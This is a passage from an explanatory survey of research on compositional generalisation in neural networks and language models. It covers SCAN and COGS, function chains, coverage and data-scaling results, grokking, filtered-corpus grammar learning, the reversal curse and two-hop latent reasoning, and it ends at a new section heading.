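The two sides largely agree about where the method stops working. Irie and Lake accept that a network trained this way will probably not generalise to very different problems. Lake and Baroni likewise say that it succeeds when a new episode falls within the distribution of training episodes, even if the query is new relative to that episode's worked examples. It is as if a network had been trained on thousands of colour-and-shape tables, each with different letters, before being given one with "red star" missing. From those tables it can learn that tables are regular, which it could not learn from 12 entries in a single table.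 The remaining dispute is mostly about whether this counts as systematicity. It does not count in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because the network could equally have been trained to treat tables as irregular.

### Chains of functions

Meta-learning is not always necessary. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained transformers simply to predict the next token in text about chains of functions. Each example gave the names of five functions and a string of six symbols. Each function was a fixed lookup table that replaced every symbol with another, for example every 1 with a 7 and every 2 with a 4. Each of the five positions in the chain had its own four functions, plus the option of leaving the string unchanged, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains.

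The transformers that learned to write out the string after every step needed only 30 to 100 chains in training to handle all 3,125 almost perfectly. They had more trouble when functions appeared in positions where they had never appeared in training. Allowing any function in any position gives 21⁵, or about 4.1 million, chains. Transformers failed on these unless the training data included some functions out of their usual positions, and even 100 such chains brought only partial success. This test is closer to Hadley's strong form of systematicity, in which a familiar word has to work in a role it never had in training.

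Transformers that learned to write only the final string did much worse, failing on new chains even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. Ramesh and colleagues explain this by the order of a network's layers. A network that answers directly must carry out the whole chain in a single pass. If it applies function F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can compute F then G, but not G then F unless it has also learned a copy of F in a layer after G. A network that writes out each step applies one function per pass, so it can run familiar functions in an unfamiliar order. Ramesh and colleagues proved that a transformer with the right weights could answer directly, but training did not find those weights.

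Direct answers did work in one case, where each chain paired one of 25 lookup tables with one of 25 ways to reorder the string. Training on 250 of the 625 pairs was enough for the network to handle the rest. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this worked because a lookup table changes the symbols and a reordering changes their positions, so the two do not interfere.

Pruthi and colleagues offer a different explanation for such mixed results, which is that some new chains have the same effect as a familiar one, while chains of random lookup tables almost never do. But no two of the 625 pairs have exactly the same effect, so equivalence cannot explain success on those pairs. Partial overlap might contribute, since two reorderings that differ by a single swap give the same result on a tenth of all strings.

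### Scale without special architecture

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether a network gets better at recombining parts just from being larger and training on more tasks. They used multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next and nothing is designed for composition. Each task was a mathematical function built from modules, which are tables of numbers. To compute the function, they multiplied each of a few modules by some strength, added them up and applied the result to an input. The network received the input and a description of the task, and had to produce the output.

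Larger networks and more training tasks both improved performance on held-out tasks. The number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and three per task, held-out scores reached 0.95 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The network could learn which task to perform from a list of modules, a verbal instruction or a few worked examples, although less direct descriptions required larger networks.

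Larger networks generalise better even though they also have more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family using a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The number of possible combinations grows much faster, from 8,008 sets of six with 16 modules to 906,192 with 32. In a large family, the general solution is therefore far more compact than a memorised one. The proof shows only that such a solution exists, and Redhardt and colleagues leave open when training is guaranteed to find it.

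The result holds only if every module appears in training and no group of modules appears only with each other. Modules that appear very rarely cause errors. The tasks are also easier than chains of functions, because the modules are added together and their order does not matter. The experiments include a grid world in which an agent pursues a mixture of goals, but no ordinary language.

In the networks that succeeded, a linear formula could recover which modules a task used from the hidden units. In the networks that failed, this information faded in the deeper layers even when the input included it explicitly. The successful networks had learned to represent the parts of a task separately, although nobody had built this in. This is part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked of an explanation in the old dispute about symbols, but it does not show that networks must develop such representations.

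### What changed after 2017

In Lake and Baroni's 2023 study, a transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of SCAN's composed "jump" commands wrong. The same architecture got almost all of them right after meta-learning, so the switch from recurrent networks to transformers does not explain the improvement on SCAN.

On COGS, by contrast, the ordinary transformer got only 6.08% of the items in the 18 word-level gaps wrong. Its accuracy over all 21 gaps was therefore at least 80%, even if it got every item in the other three wrong. The best average in 2020 was 35%, so much of the early failure on COGS must have come from how those networks were set up and trained. Architecture also mattered in the experiments on chains of functions, where even a one-layer transformer learned to generalise from data on which recurrent networks failed.

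Larger models don't always handle new combinations better. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues in which larger pretrained models, after fine-tuning, did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Larger models were better at learning from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. High scores on SCAN and COGS from today's much stronger models would be hard to interpret, because both benchmarks have been public for years and may be in the models' training data.

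Some of the failures come from the format of the task. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the COGS formulas strongly affected scores. Variables such as x₁ and x₂ are numbered by word position, so a very long sentence requires numbers that never appeared in training. A network could represent the meaning of such a sentence correctly and still write the wrong formula. Writing out intermediate steps also changes the format, and in the experiments on chains of lookup tables, networks reached near-perfect accuracy with these steps but failed without them.

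The most consistent factor in whether a model can recombine parts is the variety of combinations in its training data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that for image models this variety mattered and the amount of data did not. The comparison is cleaner on SCAN, where Lake and Baroni kept commands with "jump" at about 10% of training presentations but varied how many different ones the network saw. Accuracy on new "jump" commands was about 1% with only the bare command in training, 38% with eight composed commands, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32. Ramesh and colleagues likewise used 100,000 training examples in every condition, and found that transformers learned to chain functions if they saw a few dozen chains in training, but not if they saw each function only by itself.

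## What in the data decides which new combinations a model gets right?

A model recombines parts better when its training data shows them in varied combinations, but knowing that the data is varied isn't enough to identify which new combinations it supports. Chang and colleagues worked out how to identify them exactly for tasks with a fixed number of input tokens and a single output token. Before any training, their method can list the new inputs that a model could get right just by swapping parts that the data shows to be interchangeable.

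### Swapping interchangeable parts

Their main task has two hops, meaning two lookups in a row, and the second uses the result of the first:

t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)

Suppose that x1 is a person, x2 is that person's relation to someone else, and x3 is a question about this second person. Cleo is Ann's boss, Bob's sister and Dan's aunt, but her name never appears in the text. The training data has four lines:

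| x1 | x2 | x3 | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | boss | city | Leeds |
| Bob | sister | city | Leeds |
| Ann | boss | pet | parrot |
| Dan | aunt | car | Fiat |

"Ann, boss" and "Bob, sister" both occur with "city" and lead to the same answer. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can swap one for the other in the third line and correctly answer "Bob, sister, pet" with "parrot". It cannot answer "Bob, sister, car" this way, because the only line about a car concerns Dan's aunt, and nothing shows that she is Bob's sister. A fifth line, "Dan, aunt, city: Leeds", would let the learner make that swap too.

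Chang and colleagues turn this idea into three definitions:

- Two fragments that fill the same positions are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data, and if both give the same output in every context they share.
- The substitution graph has a node for every possible input. An edge joins two inputs if swapping k-equivalent fragments turns one into the other.
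- The k-coverage of a dataset contains the training inputs and every input that a path in this graph connects to one of them.

With k = 1, "Bob, sister, pet" is one edge away from the third training line, so it is inside coverage. The only neighbour of "Bob, sister, car" is "Ann, boss, car", which is not in the training data either, so both are outside. Under the more common definition, "Bob, sister, car" would count as in-domain, because finding Cleo from "Bob, sister" and finding her car are both steps used in the training data.

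A higher k guards against coincidence. If Eve's friend Frank also lives in Leeds, a learner with k = 1 will treat him as interchangeable with Cleo and predict that he owns a parrot. With k = 2, two fragments must share two contexts before the learner swaps them. The four lines above would then support no swaps, because Ann's boss and Bob's sister share only "city".

Whether the held-out pair "red star" lies inside coverage depends on what counts as the output. If the whole code is one output, no two words are interchangeable, since replacing "red" with "blue" turns KW into LW. Coverage then contains only the 12 training pairs. If each letter is a separate task, "red" and "blue" are interchangeable for the second letter, because "red circle" and "blue circle" both have W there. Replacing "blue" with "red" in "blue star" therefore gives Z as the second letter of "red star". Likewise, replacing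 "circle" with "star" in "red circle" gives K as the first letter. A model that treats the letters separately can get "red star" right by swapping alone.

### How much evidence a model needs

Chang and colleagues filled both lookup tables with random entries over 50 tokens, so that no entry could be inferred from the others. They withheld 30% of each table's entries and trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on random combinations of the rest. On inputs that required a withheld entry, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training lasted. As with the code for "purple circle", nothing in the data determines the answer, so this result is a check on the set-up and provides little evidence about transformers.

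The new combinations of permitted entries are more informative. With 5,000 training examples, coverage at k = 1 already included every test combination, but one shared context was not enough in practice. In models trained on 10,000 examples, accuracy rose with the number of shared contexts supporting the necessary swap, and the models learned cases with few shared contexts late or not at all. Accuracy rose abruptly to 100% at about 20,000 training examples.

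In these networks, pairs that led to the same intermediate result produced similar internal states, and the states were more similar when the pairs shared more contexts. Replacing one of these states with the state from a different pair changed the network's answer to match that other pair. In the example, the network had formed an internal code for Cleo without ever seeing her name.

How fast does the required data grow with the number of tokens, n? Chang and colleagues proved that a learner relying on swaps can handle every new combination of familiar steps, with high probability, once it has about n^c examples, where

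c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

up to logarithmic factors. A rough version of the argument goes like this:

1. There are n² pairs (x1, x2) and about n intermediate results, so about n pairs lead to each result. The learner has to link all the pairs in such a group through swaps.
2. If the training data contains N of the n³ possible inputs, a given pair occurs with a given x3 with probability p = N/n³. Two pairs then share np² contexts on average.
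3. When this average is small, the chance that two pairs share at least k contexts is roughly (np²)^k, ignoring constants.
4. Each pair has about n possible partners, so it can expect one link when n(np²)^k is about 1. A little more data, by a logarithmic factor, links the whole group.
5. Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives N = n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

For k of at least 2, they also proved that such a learner will probably fail on some two-hop tasks if it has less data than this. The table shows how the required data changes when the number of tokens doubles.

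| Shared contexts required (k) | Exponent (c) | Data needed when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 times as much |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| 4 | 2.375 | 5.2 times |
| very many | close to 2.5 | 5.7 times |

The number of possible inputs grows eightfold with each doubling, so a model needs to see a smaller share of them, but the number it needs to see still rises steeply.

The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the prediction for k = 2. At that rate, going from 50 tokens to 200 would raise the requirement from 20,000 examples to about 460,000. Chang and colleagues found exponents of 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28 for models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion weights, so making the model about 20 times larger did not slow the growth in the data required. The exponent for Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, was also within the predicted range. But the measurements covered only 50 to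 200 tokens and located each threshold only to within 25%, which could shift an exponent by about 0.2. The results are consistent with exponents from 2 to 2.5 but don't establish which k describes these networks.

### When one part affects the answer twice

Now suppose the question is how Cleo signs her letters. She signs "Ms Reed" to an employee and "C." to her brother, so the answer depends on both who she is and the relation. "Ann, boss" and "Bob, sister" both still refer to Cleo, but they no longer give the same output. A learner can swap "Ann, boss" only for another pair that refers to Cleo by the same relation, such as "Gus, boss" if Gus also works for her.

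Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. The token x2 affects the output along two paths, through f1 and directly. In a random table over 50 tokens, a pair shares its intermediate result with about 50 other pairs, but on average only one of those also has the same x2, so most of the evidence for swapping disappears.

As a result, the networks did not fully learn the task in the time that was enough for the ordinary two-hop task, even with 50,000 training examples out of about 61,000 possible combinations of permitted entries. Neither a model with 1.5 billion weights nor Mamba did better. After 36,000 passes through the data, one network reached 96%, but it had formed a separate internal code for each combination of intermediate result and x2, as if Cleo the boss and Cleo the sister were two different people.

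Writing out the intermediate result reduces the data needed but does not remove this problem. With a chain of thought, the exponent for three hops fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens required about 3.4 times as much data instead of six. The exponent was nearly the same for tasks with two, three and five hops, because each became a sequence of single lookups.

On the task with path ambiguity, a chain of thought raised accuracy but did not make it perfect. Once the model has written "Cleo", the answer depends only on Cleo, the relation and the question. Chang and colleagues hypothesise that the model still makes errors because learning this from swaps requires training examples that agree on all three but differ in x1, and these are rare. In support, they found that the network's internal state at the intermediate result still depended partly on x2, which did not happen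 in the ordinary two-hop task.

### Facts that appear only on their own

Ordinary text often states single facts as well as combinations of them, and the same fact can come first or second in a combination. To study this case, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, 40,000 in total, in the style of "Barack's wife is Michelle". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these and on about 274,000 two-hop facts, such as the year Barack's wife was born. They left a random 5% of the single facts out of all the two-hop facts used in training.

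The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on new combinations of the other 95% had never exceeded 9.2%. When training continued for around 50 times as long, that accuracy rose to almost 100%. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. Memorising everything means storing about 314,000 facts, while performing two lookups in a row requires at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 entries. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training also included weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, as this explanation predicts.

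A higher ratio of two-hop facts to single facts made memorising harder and shortened the delay before generalisation. With 18 two-hop facts for each single fact, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had fully fitted its training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not shorten the delay. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also reports that models with enough single and combined facts do not need the very long training. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) raised the ratio by adding data to 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of real questions, and again found delayed generalisation once the ratio passed a threshold.

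For the set-aside 5% of facts, however, accuracy on combinations was still zero after 2 million steps, even though the network had learned each fact individually. Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the order of the layers, much as Ramesh and colleagues did for chains of functions. The lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second, so the upper layers need their own copy of every fact they use. Training only leads them to store facts that serve as a second step. When the task was to compare two entities, for instance by age, the network looked up both facts in the lower layers, and it succeeded even on set-aside facts.

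Later experiments tested the two steps separately. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a network could eventually use a set-aside fact as the first step but never as the second. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) removed certain facts from the second step only. The network then failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts as the second step, though it could still use them as the first.

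Changing the architecture helps. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the network used the same weights for both steps. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when the second fact was set aside and to 84% when both were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the same design scored 79% and 66% in the same two cases.

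Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the standard architecture and changed the data. In the usual format, "pet" is the second input token in a single fact such as "Cleo, pet: parrot" but the third in a two-hop question such as "Ann, boss, pet". They therefore showed the model each single fact a second time, with a placeholder token that moved "pet" to third position. Accuracy on combinations of set-aside facts rose from near zero to perfect, although the model saw no two-hop examples that used those facts. The result is a significant correction to Wang and colleagues, who had concluded that the architecture would have to share memory between layers, but it comes from a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations.

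The coverage account helps explain why the placeholder works. Functional equivalence applies only to fragments in the same positions, so "Cleo" cannot replace "Ann, boss". With the placeholder, both fragments have two tokens and come before the same questions with the same answers, which makes them interchangeable. A set-aside fact in the new format can then serve as a second step.

Venuto and Venuto also removed parts of their method one at a time, and the results fit this reading. When only the set-aside facts appeared in the new format, the two formats shared no contexts, and the network failed on combinations of those facts. When only some of the set-aside facts appeared in it, the network partly succeeded. Without any two-hop examples, it could not answer two-hop questions.

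### Links between training tasks

A similar requirement applies when the parts are whole modules. *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks that each mix a few modules in varying proportions, like those of Redhardt and colleagues. One network generates the data, and a second learns from it without being told which modules a task uses.

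Suppose each task mixes two of six modules, and training covers 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. Every module appears in training, which Schug and colleagues call compositional support, but the learner will probably still fail on a mixture of 1 and 6. Each module has one row of weights per hidden unit, and the order of these units is arbitrary. Mixing 1 with 2 forces both to use the same order, but no task forces modules 1 to 3 to use the same order as modules 4 to 6. Adding module 1 to module 6 then combines rows that do not correspond.

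Adding mixtures of modules 3 and 4 to the training data solves the problem. Schug and colleagues call this condition connected support, which means that shared modules link every kind of training task to every other, directly or through a chain. They proved that a learner that fits such data perfectly will handle any mixture of the six modules. Three random tasks from each of the five kinds, 15 in all, are enough. With 100 modules, a chain would cover 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs and require 297 tasks.

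This requires far fewer combinations than the two-hop task, where models needed about a third of all the permitted combinations at 50 tokens. The proof assumes unlimited examples of each task, a learner of the same size as the network that generates the data, and modules that add together. It concerns hypernetworks, in which one network produces the weights of another, so it does not apply directly to language models. But the ordinary networks that Redhardt and colleagues scaled up also needed connected training tasks.

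Connected support is an all-or-nothing condition, whereas real datasets differ by degrees. Pruthi and colleagues therefore measured module coverage, which compares where each function appears in the training chains and in the test chains. For each position in the chain, they computed

D = Σ p_test × log(p_test / p_train)

where the sum runs over all functions and p is the share of chains that have a given function in that position. They then averaged D over the positions. D is 0 if the shares are identical. If each of six functions comes first in a sixth of the training chains, but one of them comes first in half of the test chains and the others in a tenth each, D is about 0.29 for that position. They used the same formula for pairs of neighbouring functions.

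Accuracy fell steadily as the position measure rose, both in models that gave only the final answer and in models that wrote out every step. When the functions were random lookup tables, changing which functions stood next to each other did little harm to the step-by-step models until some pairs never appeared in training.

Chang and colleagues test new inputs to one fixed task, and the interchangeable units are fragments of an input. Pruthi and colleagues instead treat each chain of functions as a new task, so the interchangeable units are whole chains that have the same effect.

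### Routes past coverage

Random tables let researchers study swapping in isolation, but they also remove regularities that a model could use in ordinary language or arithmetic. A random table over 50 tokens has 2,500 unrelated entries. If the order of the two inputs doesn't matter, as in addition, only 1,275 entries are independent. A model that learns this can fill in the rest without having seen them, even where no swap would reach them. In other tasks, one of the inputs never affects the output, and a model that learns this can ignore that input everywhere.

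Chang and colleagues classify such cases as generalisation from the properties of a function. They list reusing one operation in several places as another way to generalise beyond coverage. In their two-hop task, f1 and f2 are different tables, so learning one doesn't help with the other. In the experiments on facts about entities, both steps use the same table, and the network with shared weights benefited from this. Chang and colleagues describe their list as preliminary, and their main experiments deliberately exclude these two kinds of generalisation.

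Coverage limits what a model can achieve by swapping, but the model may have other means. Chang and colleagues would attribute success outside coverage to those other means, so such success does not refute their account. Their definition also requires inputs of a fixed length, so it gives no figure for how much of ordinary language lies inside coverage. They suggest that models may fail on rare combinations in natural text because too few shared contexts support them, but they did not test this.

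Pruthi and colleagues offer some evidence from a realistic task. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that solved the same problem as the test program, and only minimally when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not just matching names to answers. But programs that solved the same problem also resembled one another in other ways, and they do not claim that equivalence between programs explains the whole gain.

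Logical relations between statements also test whether a model does more than swap interchangeable fragments. Anyone who reads that Cleo is Bob's sister can infer that Bob is Cleo's sibling. But if a text only ever states such facts in one direction, it contains no fragments that could be swapped to reach that inference. Language models are known to fail at reversing facts, and Chang and colleagues interpret these failures as a sign that the models rely on swapping.

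## Can a model infer what was left out of its corpus?

A text can imply things that it never states. A list of a city's distances from other cities implies the city's location, and thousands of ordinary phrases may imply that a rarer one is grammatical. To test whether a model draws such inferences, researchers keep every direct statement of the implied information out of its training data and then ask the model for that information.

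### Grammar without direct examples

Direct evidence for a grammatical construction consists of sentences that contain it. Indirect evidence consists of other sentences from which a learner could infer that it is grammatical, a distinction that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) takes from research on how people acquire language. Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training*, tested what models learn when the direct evidence is missing. Their method has four steps:

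1. Write a rule that detects sentences with a certain construction.
2. Remove those sentences from a corpus, in this case English Wikipedia text.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.
4. Test it on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect that makes one of them ungrammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

In one minimal pair, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is compared with the same sentence ending in "herself". The model has to match the pronoun to "adults", although "Victoria" is closer. The filter removes corpus sentences in which a pronoun of this kind follows a subject containing a clause such as "who left Victoria". It keeps "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which shows that the pronoun agrees with the subject, but not which noun it agrees with when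 a clause in the subject contains another noun.

Removing the direct evidence generally had only modest effects. Transformers predicted text better than LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, but did no better on the minimal pairs, so better text prediction did not lead to better generalisation from indirect evidence.

Some of the filters were narrower than the method's name suggests. The passive filter removed only passives that used words from the test, so the model still saw plenty of others. A small drop in accuracy after filtering also means little if the model wouldn't have learned the construction from the unfiltered corpus either. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained models on the unfiltered corpus with the same recipe. On two of the 15 phenomena, these models chose the grammatical sentence only 55% and 31% of the time, where guessing would give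 50%.

### "A beautiful five days"

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied one unusual construction in more depth. English normally puts the number before the adjective ("five beautiful days") and does not allow "a" before a plural noun, yet "a beautiful five days" is acceptable. The construction appeared in 2,448 of the 11.5 million utterances in their 100-million-word corpus (about 0.02%).

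They compared the phrase with four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Each version received the score

(1/n) × log(p_model / p_freq)

where n is the number of tokens, p_model is the probability the model gives the phrase in context, and p_freq is the probability based only on how common each token is. Dividing by p_freq keeps a phrase from losing merely because it contains rare words. The model passes only if the correct phrase beats all four faulty ones.

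Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the tests, and models trained without any of the 2,448 examples passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin flips. A fairer baseline is 20%, because a model that ranked the five phrases at random would put the correct one first that often, but 47% is well above that too. Simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words passed none of the tests.

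The models also learned the real English word order more easily than an invented one. When Misra and Mahowald replaced every example with a scrambled version, such as "five beautiful a days", the resulting models passed only 37% of tests on the scrambled order, but about 43% of equivalent tests on the real order, which was missing from their corpus.

The detection rule found 17 of 18 examples in a hand-checked sample, so it could have missed some in the corpus. To test how much missed examples might matter, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the real examples in the corpus with scrambled ones and kept the rest. The models' accuracy on the scrambled order barely changed, so a few hundred missed examples are unlikely to explain the 47%.

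They then removed possible sources of indirect evidence as well, one at a time:

- Phrases such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time" treat a plural amount as a single thing. Without them, the models gave the missing construction a much lower score.
- Adjectives follow "a" or "an" 14.6 times as often as numbers do. Evening out these frequencies also lowered the score.
- Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" look most like the missing construction, but removing them made almost no difference.

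Removing a large amount of unrelated text did less harm than removing the useful phrases. The adjective effect also appeared in a simple model that uses only the three preceding words, so part of the success comes from a surface pattern in the words that follow "a". The effect of phrases like "a few days" did not appear in that model, which suggests the transformers had learned something more abstract about amounts.

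Misra and Mahowald put half of the original examples back into the corpus, choosing either those with varied words or those that reused the same ones. Models generalised better from the varied half, as with "jump" in SCAN. Even models that saw no examples gave a low probability to phrases that people dislike, such as "a blue five pencils", in which the adjective describes each pencil and not the group. But these tests measure only the probability a model gives a phrase, so they do not show that the models understood it.

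### How far does a child's share of text go?

These experiments bear on an old argument in linguistics called the poverty of the stimulus. The argument is that children hear too little evidence to rule out many wrong grammars, yet reliably learn the right one, so they must have some innate knowledge of language. For example, a child could form questions by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules correctly turn "The man will leave" into "Will the man leave?". The first rule fails only on longer sentences such as "The man who is tall will leave", which it turns into "Is the man who tall will leave?" instead of "Will the man who is tall leave?".

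Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four such cases on 10 to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, roughly what a child hears by the age of five. Besides question formation, they covered:

- islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of ("Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?")
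- binding ("The boy said the girl likes herself", not "himself")
- the contraction "wanna" ("When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?")

The table gives the share of minimal pairs that models got right, where chance is 50%. The last column is for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it.

| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10M words, no direct evidence | Transformer, 50M words, no direct evidence | Transformer, 50M words, with direct evidence | 5-gram model, 50M words, no direct evidence |
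|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 76% | 61% |
| Question formation | 56% | 54% | 54% | 57% |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 62% | 43% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 75% | 75% |

The transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena with only 10 million words of training data and no direct evidence. But the 5-gram model did slightly better on questions, even though it cannot represent which clause a verb belongs to. The transformers' above-chance scores on questions are therefore weak evidence that they learned the right rule. The results for islands and binding are more convincing because the transformers clearly beat the 5-gram model.

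Direct evidence made no consistent difference. Children master these constructions between about three and six years of age, and Yang and colleagues conclude that models use additional text less efficiently than children do, although the tests for children and models differ too much for an exact comparison. They also tried to help the models, for example by training them first on nested brackets or by guiding their attention along each sentence's structure. These changes improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four phenomena. The results count against the claim that innate grammar is the only way to generalise here, but they do not explain how children learn these constructions from so little data.

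### Tracing the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might help and then remove them. Dai and colleagues instead searched the whole corpus with influence functions, a method for estimating how much each training sentence affects a given behaviour. In its basic form, the estimated rise in test error from leaving out sentence i is

(1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

where N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ records how the error on sentence i changes as each weight changes, and q does the same for the error on the minimal pairs. If the two vectors point in similar directions, learning the sentence also improves performance on the test. The matrix H corrects for how sharply the training error curves in different directions. Dai and colleagues used an approximation of H and adjusted the scores so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate.

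For each of the 15 phenomena, they set aside the direct evidence and selected the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then removed these sentences and retrained the model. Accuracy fell 3 to 44 percentage points more (median about 12) than after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the sentences selected for a different phenomenon typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the selected sentences helped with their own phenomenon, not just with grammar in general.

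The direct evidence stayed in the corpus, which means models rely on indirect evidence even when direct examples are available. For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the same number of indirect ones.

Many of the influential sentences share part of the tested structure. For example, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" helps a model prefer "this sketch" to "this sketches". Where the measure applied, influential sentences met the structural conditions of a phenomenon's filter at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. However, the largest drops generally came on phenomena the models had barely learned, and Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed. They also cite several studies in which models generalised poorly, including *Can Language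 Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*.

### Facts stated in one direction

A grammatical rule appears in thousands of sentences, whereas a fact about one person may appear in only a few. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They made up facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", wrote 30 versions of each and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The name always came first for some of these invented people, and the description always came first for others.

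When asked to name the person who fit a description, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time if the description had come before the name in training, and 0% of the time if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The failure also occurred when the model was given the name and asked for the description. Accuracy was 50.0% if the name had come first in training and 0.1% if the description had.

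Next-token training helps to explain this. A sentence that starts with "Uriah Hawthorne" trains the model to predict what follows the name, and the model's error on that sentence does not fall if it also becomes more likely to produce the name after the title. But people often state a fact in both orders, so a good learner could come to expect the reversed statement too. Berglund and colleagues tried to teach this by including facts about other people in both orders, but neither this nor a much larger dataset helped. Models could, however, reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

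The reversal curse also seems to affect facts about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time when asked questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?". When asked about the parents it had named correctly, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This comparison is harder to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and the company may have trained the model to withhold personal information.

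The failure depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Their method puts the missing direction into the training data, so the model no longer has to infer it.

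### Two facts from separate documents

If one document states that Russ is married to Hay and another that Hay was born in a town called Showing, a reader of both can work out where Russ's spouse was born. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether language models can do the same. They used ordinary English sentences instead of the random tables in the synthetic two-hop tasks. They made up 693 pairs of these facts and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The training data also included the combined question and its answer for 450 of the pairs, to teach the models the task, and the other 243 pairs were the test set.

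The models learned the individual facts and usually answered the combined questions when they could write out the intermediate step ("Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing"). When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance.

In the synthetic experiments, the order of the layers explained much of this kind of failure. Balesni and colleagues therefore forced one model to store facts about marriages in its lower layers and facts about birthplaces in higher ones, but it still failed. They had pointed out that if order were the only problem, facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, giving around 50% accuracy without any intervention. Training the model to represent the spouse internally did not help either.

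They suspect that the model learns "Hay" in two separate roles, as an answer to produce in the fact about the marriage and as a name to look up in the fact about the birthplace. An internal state that works for producing a name may not work for looking up facts about it. Writing the name down solves the problem, because the model then reads it like any other word in its input.

Models could sometimes answer immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when one of the facts came from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite language. The model could state almost all the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions, or roughly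 30% of those for which it could state both facts. No document could have contained the answers, so the model must have combined the facts internally.

Tests on real-world facts cannot show whether a model can infer what was left out of its corpus, because the answer to a question that combines facts may appear somewhere in the pretraining text. Balesni and colleagues found that frontier models of the time answered such questions better when they wrote out intermediate steps, and that the gap may shrink as models get larger.

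### A city known only by its distances

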